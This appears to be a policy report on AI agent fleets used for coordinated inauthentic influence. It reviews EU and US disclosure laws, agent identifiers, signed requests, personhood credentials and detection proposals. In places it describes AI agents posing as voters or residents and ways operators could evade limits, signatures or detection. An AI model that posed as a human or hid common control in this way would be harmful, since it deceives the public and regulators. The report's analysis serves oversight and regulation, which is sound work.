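The test can cover more than false names, because a page with a real owner can still deceive its followers about its purpose. *It takes a village to manipulate the media* studied networks of Facebook pages, groups and verified profiles that repeatedly shared the same political news links almost simultaneously in the months before Italy's 2018 and 2019 elections. Some networks were openly political, while others presented themselves as non-political.

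The planning campaign is the main difficulty for this position. A defender could argue that 300 comments are deceptive because they imply 300 supporters. But the test then depends on what readers infer and whether they notice the labels, which is much harder to check than whether an article was copied. A narrow reading of deception can instead permit too much. Rogers and Righetti conclude that as Meta narrowed its definition, activities that once counted as CIB could stay on the platform.

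### Replacing inauthenticity with manipulation

Some researchers think the definitions should never have relied on inauthenticity. Thiele and colleagues argue that the concept confuses false appearances with the real problem, an intent to manipulate. It also fits poorly on sites such as Reddit, where sincere users hide their names. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, an overview on the website of the researcher Fabio Giglietto, describes the field as moving in this direction. The legal scholar evelyn douek, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, wrote in 2020 that little online content is truly authentic or free of attempts to game the algorithms.

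Thiele and colleagues direct attention to the person or organization that commissions a campaign, and model the decision as a calculation of expected benefit:

EU = p_W × U_W − (1 − p_W) × C_F − p_D × p_P × C_P − C

Here p_W is the chance that the campaign succeeds, U_W is the value of success and C_F is the cost of failure. The next term is the product of the chance of detection, the chance of punishment after detection and the cost of that punishment. C is the cost of running the campaign.

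Suppose permission for the warehouse is worth $1 million to the retailer, a campaign has a 10 percent chance of securing it, and failure costs nothing extra. A campaign that uses fake residents has a 20 percent chance of being detected and, if detected, a 50 percent chance of a $200,000 penalty.

| | Staff posing as residents | Agents posing as residents | Labeled agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
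| Expected punishment | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Running cost | $150,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected benefit | −$70,000 | $75,000 | $95,000 |

With these invented figures, a deceptive campaign that would have lost money with human staff becomes worthwhile with cheap agents. The labeled campaign is better still, because the retailer has nothing to hide. It remains the best choice unless the labels cut its chance of success below 8 percent.

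But the shift to manipulation doesn't settle the planning case. Thiele and colleagues define manipulation as influence combined with deception, so the labeled campaign seems to fall outside their definition too. *Just the tip of the iceberg?* (Milzner, Thiele and Gong, 2025), a review of 83 studies, also defines these campaigns as "intentional and deceptive". The proposal mostly keeps deception in the test but changes which kind matters.

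Manipulative intent is also harder to observe than a false name. The Weizenbaum Institute, where Thiele works, acknowledges that matching posts don't prove it. Thiele and colleagues suggest looking for clues in a campaign's scale, how elaborate its content is and how much effort goes into disguise. Disguise may indicate how much the people behind the campaign stand to lose from exposure. Elaborate content used to suggest an operator with money, but Annett Heft, another of the researchers, notes that language models could make it much cheaper. A small operator may soon be able to run a campaign that looks government-funded.

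### Limiting scale

A third position is that a very large number of accounts or posts can be a problem even if everyone knows who is behind them. X's account limit and TikTok's ban on bulk automation already roughly follow this position, and they are the rules most likely to stop the planning campaign.

The argument for such limits is that people can only pay attention to so much. The Weizenbaum Institute describes a tactic called pollution, in which a campaign floods a community with so much content that the network becomes unusable. It also describes networks during the Syrian civil war that posted identical messages with little attempt at concealment. A flood of posts from an honest operator can crowd out other people just as effectively. A business can also easily understand a numerical limit in advance, and a platform can enforce it without guessing at intent.

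But the number of accounts is a poor measure of influence. Giglietto's overview summarizes a 2026 study by Appel of the deceptive networks that Meta identified around the 2020 US election. The networks reached 37 million US Facebook users, but three of them accounted for about 80 percent of that reach, and most of it came from reshares by accounts outside the networks. People who had seen the content seemed worse at telling true from false than people who hadn't, but the gap disappeared once the study controlled for earlier differences between the groups. IntelEye's roughly 1,000 working accounts also achieved little, if Sellek is right.

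Cheap AI has not produced a sharp increase in fake accounts everywhere. Two Six Technologies, a security company that tracks Russian and Chinese influence operations, found that each country's inauthentic accounts on X fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 from 2024 to 2026, while the number of posts fell by half. It concluded that the operators were probably using AI to improve their content. The company could count only the accounts it had identified, so it would have missed any agents that passed for ordinary users.

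A fixed limit would also be easiest for dishonest operators to avoid. The retailer would exceed a limit of ten by registering its 300 store accounts under its own name, but a fraudster could stay within it by registering 30 shell companies with ten accounts each.

### Treating coordination as collective action

Coordination can also be an ordinary part of political life. Unions, fan clubs and protest movements try to get many people to say the same thing at once, and people who can't afford advertising may have no other way to be heard. Giglietto and colleagues point to the danger of silencing activists and to how little platforms reveal about their enforcement. Giglietto's overview also cites research by Kulichkina (2026) on China's 2022 COVID protests, in which the same features of social media helped protesters organize and helped the authorities suppress them. A rule against coordination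 itself would have affected protesters and authorities alike.

This is a strong reason not to treat matching behavior as an offense, but it depends on there being people behind the accounts. When 300 union members send the same letter, each has decided to send it and could have refused. The retailer's 300 planning agents reflect one company's decision. The right to act together therefore protects the customers with the shared assistant much better than it protects the planning campaign, although the retailer still has a right to speak for itself.

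Political organizations can also exploit the protection by encouraging supporters to copy one another. According to Giglietto's overview, Jovanovic-Harrington (2026) found that Serbia's SNS party relied on decentralized imitation, which detection methods built for centrally run bot farms miss. The party's supporters may be real, but outsiders can't easily tell how freely each one joined in.

AI assistants make individual decisions harder to count. A customer who reads and approves a review has decided to publish it, but one who tells an assistant to review every purchase has made a single decision that could produce fifty reviews, most of which the customer will never read. Those reviews don't make any one product look more popular than it is, since each still represents one buyer, but they may reveal very little about what that buyer thinks.

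## What must AI agents disclose today?

In the EU, most AI agents that talk to the public must now identify themselves as AI. In the United States, the duty depends on the state and on whether the agent is selling something, seeking votes, acting as a companion or making a phone call.

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets disclosure duties. Some fall on the provider, which develops an AI system (or has someone develop it) and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, which uses the system. The operator of an agent is therefore a deployer, unless the use is purely personal. A retailer that builds and uses its own agents is both provider and deployer.

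The text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 50*, contains four duties:

- Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make sure that others can detect it as AI-made.
- Deployers must inform people exposed to a system that recognizes emotions or categorizes people by biometric data.
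- Deployers must label deepfakes and certain AI-written text on matters of public interest.

Each duty has an exception for systems that the law authorizes for fighting crime. The marking duty also exempts standard editing, such as correcting grammar.

Article 50 of the AI Act took effect on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, delayed the Act's main rules on high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028 but barely changed the timing of Article 50. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2 to start marking their output. The other duties had no grace period, so all of Article 50 now applies.

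### When an agent must identify itself

The most important disclosure for agents is telling people they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this requirement to agents that can interact with people while carrying out a task, such as making a booking or negotiating a contract, and list social media bots as an example. If a provider can't tell in advance whether an agent will interact with people, it should design the agent to identify itself as AI wherever such contact is reasonably likely.

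Providers can rarely rely on the exception for obvious cases. The Commission limits it to situations where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a help-desk chatbot open to the public doesn't, even though most people know such chatbots exist.

The notice must also be specific. It isn't enough to mention AI in the terms of service, call the agent an "assistant" or announce that a website uses AI. One prominent notice at the start usually suffices, but an agent must also identify itself when someone asks what it is. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice.

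The duty doesn't cover AI text that a person properly reviews and sends, so a Reddit user who checks and posts fifty AI-written comments doesn't have to give notice under this rule. An agent isn't exempt merely because a human could step in. Agents that only click "like" are hard to classify because the guidelines define interaction as a two-way exchange with a conversational or responsive character, and a like contains no words in which to give notice.

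The guidelines require agents to disclose both that they are artificial and "the person on whose behalf they are acting". If regulators enforce this, each of a hotel chain's agents would have to name the chain.

But the guidelines aren't binding, and Article 50 itself requires only that people be told they are dealing with an AI system. When the guidelines were still a draft, the legal news site Conventus Law pointed out that the Act doesn't use the word "agent". If a regulator fined a provider because its agents left out the name, the provider could argue that the Commission had added a duty that isn't in the Act, and only the EU's Court of Justice could settle that.

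It is also unclear whether an agent that an agency runs for a client should name the agency or the client. The guidelines refer to the delegation of authority, which suggests the client, but a client could set up a company with an uninformative name and have the agent name that instead.

### Labels for deepfakes and public-interest text

The EU AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission reads "existing" to include someone who could plausibly exist. On that reading, an AI-generated photo of an invented voter is a deepfake, and the operator must label it even if they did not mean to deceive anyone. Satirical and artistic works need only a discreet disclosure.

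The rule on text covers published text that informs the public about matters of public interest, such as politics, public health or consumer safety. It also covers local matters and opinions. The retailer's AI-written comments in favor of its warehouse would therefore need a label, but its product descriptions generally wouldn't, unless they made claims about topics such as health or sustainability.

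An operator can omit the AI label on text if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must check the substance, including the facts, and the exemption no longer applies if AI changes the substance afterward. The Commission also expects operators to make the responsible person's identity and contact details easy to find. A campaign that checks every post this way can therefore omit the label, but it should name who is responsible.

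Private people who make deepfakes for purely personal reasons don't have to label them, even if they post them on social media. Systems developed and used solely for scientific research are also exempt. The guidelines cite a study that tests whether people can tell a spoken AI from a human. A secret experiment like the University of Zurich's on Reddit might therefore be exempt from the notice rule, although research ethics would still apply.

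If a consultant runs fifty AI agents posing as voters in an EU country, the agents must identify themselves as AI, and the consultant must label the agents' photos and any political posts that nobody reviewed. A consultant who built the agents from a freely available model, as the Israeli company IntelEye did with DeepSeek, is also the provider. Article 50 doesn't apply directly to companies that supply only the underlying model, so the consultant, who most wants to hide the agents, would have every duty except marking any output made with someone else's finished AI tools.

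### The code of practice and EU enforcement

The voluntary code of practice on labeling covers marks and labels but not the notice that an agent is AI, so providers must work out their own methods for that notice. Independent experts drafted the code, which came out on June 10, 2026. The law firm Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that the Commission judged the code adequate on July 8. Companies that sign and follow it have an accepted way to show compliance, while others must show that their own methods are good enough.

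According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organizations had signed by November 18, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The section for providers had 103 signatories and the section for deployers had 219, so 56 organizations had signed both.

National authorities do most of the enforcement, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms the limit is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000. No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 50 by early December 2026, four months after it took effect.

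### California's bot law

California has regulated undisclosed bots since July 2019. Its law defines a bot as an automated online account where all or substantially all of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. If an employee and an agent each write half of an account's posts, the account probably isn't a bot under this definition.

Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a person breaks the law only if they:

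1. use a bot to communicate or interact online with someone in California
2. intend to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity
3. do so in order to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication
4. aim to encourage a purchase or sale of goods or services, or to influence a vote in an election

Someone who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the account is a bot isn't liable.

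A restaurant whose bot poses as a diner and describes a made-up meal meets all four conditions. If the bot poses as a human employee but only gives correct opening hours, the restaurant may not meet the third, because the message is true. The 20,000 comments sent to the South Coast air quality board fall outside the law because a board's vote isn't an election.

The law also defines an "online platform" as a site or app with at least 10 million monthly US visitors or users in most of the past 12 months. This definition matters only for the exemption of platforms' service providers, which Epiq's *Not Even Bots Are Safe From California Law Makers* also mentions. The ban applies to bots anywhere online, including on a small local forum.

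A 2025 bill, *California AB 410* (2025), would have gone further by creating a separate duty for anyone who uses a bot to communicate autonomously. But a 2026 edition of the code still lists only the original act for *California § 17941* (2018). Ordinary bills passed later in 2026 would not take effect before January 2027, so the 2018 wording still applies.

California's bot law sets no penalty of its own, but the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law. The attorney general doesn't appear to have brought a public case over an undisclosed bot in the seven years since the bot law took effect.

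### State laws on chatbots

Maine's rule is broader than California's. Since September 2025, businesses there must give clear notice when they use a chatbot or similar technology in trade with consumers in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is human. The rule applies regardless of the content of the conversation, and a business can break it without intending to deceive anyone.

Utah's narrower 2024 law, which legislators relaxed in 2025, requires a business to disclose its use of generative AI in a consumer transaction only if the customer clearly asks. People in licensed occupations, like doctors, must disclose it without being asked in high-risk interactions, such as when the AI collects health data and gives personal advice. A business is protected if its AI identifies itself at the start and throughout the conversation.

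New York and California have laws on companion chatbots, which simulate an ongoing human relationship. Since November 2025, operators in New York must tell users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start and at least every three hours of continued use. California's law took effect in January 2026 and requires notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. It also requires a reminder every three hours for users known to be minors. Both laws exclude ordinary customer service bots.

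Both laws were written for users who chose the product. An agent that befriends a voter under an invented name may behave just like a companion chatbot, but the voter never signed up for one, so a regulator would struggle to apply either law.

New York's governor wrote to companion chatbot companies in November 2025 to say that the state's law was in force. As of early December 2026, there appear to have been no public penalties under the disclosure rules of these four laws.

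### Synthetic performers and AI voices

Since June 2026, New York has required anyone who produces an ad that they know contains a synthetic performer to disclose this conspicuously. A synthetic performer is a digital figure that seems to be a human performer but isn't recognizable as any real one. The law exempts audio ads, and ads for films or games if they use the figure in the same way as the film or game does. Media companies that merely carry an ad aren't liable.

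A paid post by one of Doublespeed's AI-generated influencers would probably need this disclosure. No penalty under the law appears to be public yet.

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial" voice, and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that this includes AI-generated voices. Callers therefore generally need prior consent to use one in a call to a mobile phone. Existing rules also require the message to state at the start who is responsible for the call, which most of the other disclosure rules don't. The caller doesn't have to say that the voice is AI, although the other rules require disclosing AI.

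Recipients can sue for $500 for each call made without their consent, or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful. The FCC's ruling carries less weight in court than it did in 2024, because the Supreme Court held in June 2025 that federal trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 Act in civil cases. The ruling also came too late to apply to Steve Kramer's fake Biden calls, which the FCC punished under other rules.

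### Federal attempts to override state laws

In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that instructed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws the administration considers burdensome, and it directed the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

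An executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress doesn't appear to have passed a general override by early December 2026, so businesses must still follow the state rules unless a court blocks them. A federal standard could extend a basic disclosure duty to states that have none, but it could replace stricter rules such as Maine's. The FCC's authority over chatbots is doubtful, since its powers mainly concern communications networks such as telephone and broadcasting.

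### What people still don't learn

| Rule | Trigger | Who must disclose | What they must disclose | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice | AI deals directly with people, unless obvious | Provider | That it is AI; under the guidelines, also whom it acts for | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU marks | AI generates audio, images, video or text | Provider | Machine-readable sign of AI origin | Same |
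| EU labels | Deepfakes; unreviewed text on public matters | Deployer | That AI made or altered it | Same |
| California bot law | Intent to deceive in order to sell or sway a vote | Person using the bot | That it is a bot | $2,500 per violation |
| Utah | Customer clearly asks | Business | That it is AI | $2,500 per violation in administrative fines |
| Maine | Consumer could mistake it for a human | Business | That it isn't human | $10,000 per intentional violation |
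| New York, companions | Start of use, then every three hours | Company offering the companion | That it isn't human | $15,000 per day |
| California, companions | Reasonable person could mistake it for a human | Company offering the companion | That it is AI | Users can sue for $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher |
| New York, advertisements | Ad knowingly uses a synthetic performer | Producer of the ad | That the performer is synthetic | $1,000, then $5,000 for later violations |
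| FCC, AI voices | Call uses an artificial voice | Caller | Who is responsible for the call | $1,500 per call in private suits |

Most of these rules require disclosing that a speaker is a machine, but not who runs it. Suppose 60 comments in an online discussion recommend the same internet provider, and each carries a truthful AI label. The labels would look the same whether 60 customers had each sent an assistant to share their opinion or the provider had sent 60 agents.

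Machine-readable marks don't help much in detecting coordination, since they identify content as AI-made but needn't record who asked for it. Two competitors could leave the same mark by using the same AI system, and an operator's marks could differ if it uses more than one system.

Some rules require a name to be disclosed, but none of those in the table requires an operator to disclose how many agents it runs. Under the FCC's rule, the caller must be named, but each person hears only their own call. The EU guidelines would put a name on every agent, though readers would have to compare names to find out how many agents shared an operator. Outside these laws, X requires bots to name their operators, and election disclaimers name whoever paid for certain political ads.

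## What further disclosure rules are proposed, and would they work?

Researchers, standards bodies and legislators have proposed disclosures that go beyond identifying an agent as a machine, though some would inform only websites or regulators.

### Identifiers for AI agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session or one running agent, a unique identifier. Much as an airliner's tail number lets an inspector look up its maintenance and incident history, the identifier would lead to information such as the company that runs the system, the system's past incidents and any other agents it has created. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), which set out an earlier version of the idea, suggests also recording the goals the user has given the agent.

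The links between agents matter most for fleets. If someone tells an agent to run an influence campaign and it creates fifty others, each one's ID would lead back to the first. In Chan and colleagues' example of scam calls, a phone company records the ID of every agent that places a call, and when victims complain, the police follow the links to the original agent and the person who started it. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably do the same by tracing internet addresses, only more slowly.

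A basic ID might not name the operator. Chan and colleagues would include the "deployer", meaning a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that runs the system for its customers. They would add the customer's identity only in high-stakes settings, and perhaps show it only to the authorities. A guest who checked the ID of a hotel chain's agent might learn which AI company runs the model but not which hotel chain is using it. The chain could also avoid links between its agents by starting all 200 separately.

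Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with agent IDs, mainly where agents move large sums of money or contact people. Services could slow down agents without IDs but should not shut them out. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests adding identifiers to existing requirements to tell people they are dealing with AI, such as the one in the EU's AI Act.

### Signed requests and NIST's project

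Web Bot Auth, a technical standard now in draft, would let websites recognize bots reliably. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, published the current version in September through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It works as follows:

1. The bot's provider publishes a public key, a long number used to check signatures, at a web address.
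2. The bot signs each request to a website with the matching private key and includes the address.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can recognize the bot next time, limit its requests or block it.

Bots now identify themselves mostly with a line of text that any other bot can copy, so signatures would make impersonation much harder. But Meunier and Major stress that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent" or whether it is harmless. Signing is voluntary, and a provider can abandon one address and set up another. The draft advises developers who want to tell two agents apart to give them separate keys and addresses, so one operator's 200 agents could look like unrelated bots.

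*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes Web Bot Auth as a way to authenticate the platform an agent runs on. If an internet provider and 60 of its customers all use the same platform, its signatures might not show whether the customers or the provider sent 60 comments recommending the provider. Readers wouldn't see the signatures anyway unless the website displayed them. A signature also doesn't prove that an AI model is involved, because an ordinary script can use the same key, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out.

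The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the missing link between agents and their operators, though mostly inside companies. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a project that would tie agents to specific users and log what each agent does. The project would exclude "external agents from untrusted sources" at first, and might later cover agents that deal with the public. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and the project was still collecting comments in November, according to NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

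Agents that deal with the public are harder to identify partly because people share passwords with them. NIST's *Back to the Future* explains that a company may then be unable to tell the agent from its user. It recommends giving agents their own identifiers, tied to whoever operates them, but warns that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

### Personhood credentials

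Personhood credentials would identify people instead of agents. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) defines them as digital credentials that let someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing anything else. A government or private body would issue one credential to each eligible person, for instance after checking a tax number. When the person signs up to a website, their device produces a cryptographic proof that they hold a valid credential they haven't yet used there. The website sees a pseudonym that works only on that site. Even if the issuer and the website compare records, they can't use the credential to trace the person.

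Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single one controls who counts as a person. One individual could therefore hold a few credentials, but not hundreds. If a site accepted four issuers and allowed one account per credential, the consultant who wants fifty fake voters could open four accounts alone and would need the credentials of at least 12 other people for the rest. If the site allowed three accounts per credential, four accomplices would be enough.

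Operators could pay people to verify accounts and hand them over to AI. Adler and colleagues expect such "authentication farms" to appear if sites don't limit how many accounts each person can verify. A limit makes this more expensive, because the operator has to recruit more people as it adds accounts.

People could also link their agents to these credentials. A site could then see that ten agents have the same controller without learning who it is. If the agents cause harm, the site could suspend all of them and refuse new ones from that person.

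This works less well for companies, because credentials belong to individual people. If one employee vouches for all 300 of a retailer's store agents, the site counts one controller, which is roughly right. If 100 employees each vouch for three, it counts 100 controllers, although the retailer still decides what every agent does.

According to Help Net Security, Reddit runs human checks only on suspicious accounts and has promised that the checks will not reveal users' real identities to Reddit, or their usernames and activity to the company that does the checking.

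### Declaring a fleet as one operator

A more direct solution would require operators to declare common control of multiple personas. Adler and colleagues explain why this matters using the example of an auction, where a buyer could have several personas make very low offers so that the seller underestimates what an item is worth. The trick would work even if each persona carried an accurate AI label, as long as the seller didn't know that one buyer controlled them all.

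Securities law already has rules of this kind, including public filings by groups of shareholders and confidential identifiers for large traders. A rule for social media would have to settle similar details:

- **Threshold.** Shareholders must file above 5 percent. A platform could set a number of accounts, or a share of the posts in one discussion.
- **Audience.** Readers can correct for a fleet only if the declaration is public, so a confidential number like a large trader's wouldn't help them.
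- **Operator.** An agency's 100 agents might serve 20 clients. Counting the agency as the operator would wrongly merge the clients, and counting each client separately would hide the agency's role.

Suppose the retailer that wants a warehouse had to declare its 300 labeled agents. The discussion page could then count them as one participant. With 10 residents in favor and 30 against, support for the warehouse would be 11 out of 41, or 27 percent, instead of the 91 percent in the raw comments. The retailer could still make its case, and the 300 shoppers who use the same AI assistant would have nothing to declare because each controls their own.

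Unlike brokers, most platforms don't check who their customers are, so they would have to either trust the declaration or verify companies that run many accounts. The rule also wouldn't cover agents that have different owners but have learned to promote one another.

### An AI Influence Observatory

Schroeder and colleagues rely more on detection than on operators' declarations. They suggest regulators could require platforms to scan continuously for unlikely patterns of coordination, with public audits of the detectors. Platforms would also have to disclose promptly when they flag an account for signs of coordinated inauthentic behavior, and give wrongly flagged users a way to respond.

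Users could turn on "AI shields" that label posts likely to come from a swarm and let people hide them. The shields would score posts locally to protect privacy. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that a swarm could game the shields by approving its own propaganda and reporting its opponents.

False positives are a serious problem for any system that warns the public about suspected accounts. Suppose 1 percent of a platform's million accounts belong to swarms, and a detector catches 80 percent of those but wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. It would flag 8,000 swarm accounts and 19,800 innocent ones, so about seven in ten warnings would be wrong. Lawful fleets would probably be wrongly flagged more often than ordinary users, since their accounts are also coordinated.

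The proposed AI Influence Observatory would be a network of universities, nongovernmental organizations and international institutions. It would standardize evidence, let approved researchers study data under controlled conditions, and publish verified reports on incidents. Regulators could use its reports in their own cases, but the observatory itself wouldn't punish anyone. It could notice campaigns that span several platforms, which a single platform may miss. Its value would depend on companies supplying the data, and Schroeder and colleagues expect some platforms to resist because fake accounts can raise engagement figures and therefore revenue. They suggest enforcing the rules through app stores and advertising markets, which could drop platforms that don't comply.

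### Pending bills and the Digital Fairness Act

The US Congress considered bot-disclosure bills in 2023. Adler and colleagues note that these would have required people to disclose that they had used AI, but not who they were. The bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. No general federal law on bot disclosure appears to have passed by early December 2026, and any bill still pending when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will expire too.

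The EU is further along with a law on a related subject. On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which aims to protect consumers as well online as offline, according to its *Commission strengthens consumer protection laws, making them fit for the digital age* (2026). Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal. Its rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force, so they are unlikely to bind anyone before 2028.

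The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would turn the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive into a regulation that applies directly in every EU country, while keeping its substance. The bans on posing as a consumer and on fake reviews should therefore survive. For widespread infringements, the Commission could itself impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

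The proposed rules on influencers come closest to covering AI agents. Influencers would have to mark each promotional post as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", and the brand would have to ensure they did. The proposal defines influencer marketing as traders using "their popularity among their audience" to promote products for payment. Doublespeed, which runs AI-generated influencers for clients, would probably fall under this definition if "their popularity" includes that of a character the trader has invented. A retailer whose agents praise its own products might not, because nobody pays it for the promotion.

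The mark would show viewers that a post is commercial, but not that the speaker is artificial or that one company runs all the influencers. On the day of the proposal, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues wrote in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026) that whether the proposal protects consumers well enough in relation to AI agents still needed careful study.

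| Proposal | Identity | Origin | Popularity | Common control | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs | AI system and the company running it; the operator only if added | Only if added | No | Through links between agents | Perhaps, if the ID includes the agent's goals |
| Web Bot Auth | A web address that websites can recognize | No | No | Only if agents share an address | No |
| Personhood credentials | That a person exists, without a name | No | Yes, roughly | For agents linked to one person's credential | No |
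| Declaration of common control | The operator, if the rule requires a name | Only if required | Yes | Yes | No |
| Swarm detection and the Observatory | Suspected fakes | Sometimes, after investigation | Suspected fake support | Suspected | Sometimes, after investigation |
| Digital Fairness Act | That a post is a paid promotion | No | No | No | Commercial purpose |

### What labels do to belief and persuasion

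The experiments on labels are narrower than these proposals and test only whether it matters to people that AI wrote a message. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and was randomly told that an expert AI model wrote it, that a human policy expert wrote it, or nothing about the author.

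The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. About 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it, so the most likely explanation, that people didn't notice or believe the labels, doesn't hold here.

Labels could still be useful despite this result. People may reasonably be persuaded by a good argument whoever wrote it. The label also described the AI as an "expert", which could have offset any distrust. Most importantly for fleets, each participant read a message with no hint that its author had a stake in the policy or was posting hundreds of others. A label saying that the warehouse's owner wrote 300 of the comments might have a larger effect, but that would need a separate experiment.

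Labels can also reduce trust in accurate information. In two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and the UK, reported in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that participants judged headlines labeled as AI-generated to be less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labeling a headline false. Participants apparently assumed that AI had written the labeled headlines without human supervision. A business that labels its agents could therefore lose some credibility that a business hiding them would keep.

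People may stop noticing labels if they appear everywhere. Chan and colleagues point out that internet users already ignore some signs that a site is untrustworthy. They suggest that software could read the IDs instead, much as browsers warn people about websites with invalid security certificates. This would work better for disclosing common control than AI authorship, because the software could group a fleet's comments together. But it would need a rule for deciding which agents to distrust, and Chan and colleagues admit it isn't clear what information would justify rejecting one.

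### Will deceivers comply?

An operator who creates fifty fake voter accounts will not disclose them voluntarily. Supporters of disclosure can answer that a legal duty makes failing to disclose an offense in itself. California's bot law requires a prosecutor to prove that the operator meant to mislead people, whereas under a duty to declare every fleet of accounts, the prosecutor would only have to prove that one operator ran the accounts and hadn't declared them.

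Easier proof helps only after someone has found the operator. In the invented figures for the warehouse campaign, the retailer gained an average of $75,000 by using agents that posed as residents, after subtracting an expected penalty of $20,000. If a disclosure duty raised the chance of punishment after detection from 50 to 90 percent, the expected penalty would rise to $36,000, and the campaign would still be profitable. Even then, making it unprofitable would require raising the penalty from $200,000 to about $528,000, or platforms would have to detect more fleets. Operators in countries that won't cooperate can ignore the penalty.

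Even a voluntary scheme might lead people to suspect operators who don't take part, according to an argument that Adler and colleagues borrow from economics: if trustworthy operators can easily prove that they are trustworthy, most will. Meunier and Major take the opposite view of unsigned web requests, writing that a website learns nothing from a missing signature.

Both can be right, depending on how many operators identify themselves. Suppose 900 of 1,000 operators are honest and the other 100 are deceptive and never identify themselves. If a tenth of the honest operators identify themselves, 910 operators remain unidentified and 11 percent of those are deceptive. If 95 percent of the honest operators do, 145 remain unidentified and 69 percent of those are deceptive. Most web requests are unsigned today, so a missing signature is still weak evidence of deception.

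Governments could also put the disclosure duty on AI companies, which are easier to find than their customers. That would miss operators who run a freely available model themselves, as IntelEye did. Chan and colleagues suggest a free service that issues IDs to people who run their own agents, modeled on the one that gives websites security certificates. This would let honest users reach services that require IDs, but dishonest users could still operate without one on services that don't.

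### Anonymous speech

In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her $100 for leaving out her name and address. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down the law. Adler and colleagues quote the Court's description of anonymous pamphleteering as "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent".

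A law requiring every operator to put a name on every agent would closely resemble Ohio's when applied to a private citizen expressing an opinion. It would be easier to defend when applied to businesses selling products, because US courts allow more compelled disclosure in advertising, and to candidates and paid political ads, because the Supreme Court has upheld disclaimers there.

The legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo argued in 2019 that even a rule requiring bots only to identify themselves as bots can threaten anonymity. If the authorities suspect that an account is an undeclared bot, a person using it under a false name may have to reveal their identity to prove otherwise.

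Personhood credentials answer much of this objection, since writers could prove they are human without giving their names. A fleet's owner could also stay unnamed. A notice reading "one operator runs these 300 accounts" would correct the false impression of popularity and reveal much less than Ohio demanded. Schroeder and colleagues likewise favor verified but anonymous posting, because real-name rules endanger dissidents and whistleblowers.

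Adler and colleagues warn that people might still speak less freely if they don't believe a credential hides their identity. A hostile government could also deny credentials to its critics. If a company keeps a list matching agent IDs to customers, hackers could steal it or a government could force the company to hand it over.

### Who might be shut out

About 850 million people have no official identity document, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions, according to estimates that Adler and colleagues cite. If websites required a credential based on government documents, many of these people, including refugees, could lose access. People who chose not to get a credential might find that others discounted what they said.

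Adler and colleagues reply that credentials need not depend on government documents and might let some people use services that now exclude them. They would make credentials optional, so a site could boost verified accounts without banning the rest. But optional credentials protect less well against fleets, because the consultant's fifty voters could still post from unverified accounts. If the site hid unverified posts, users would in practice need a credential to be read.

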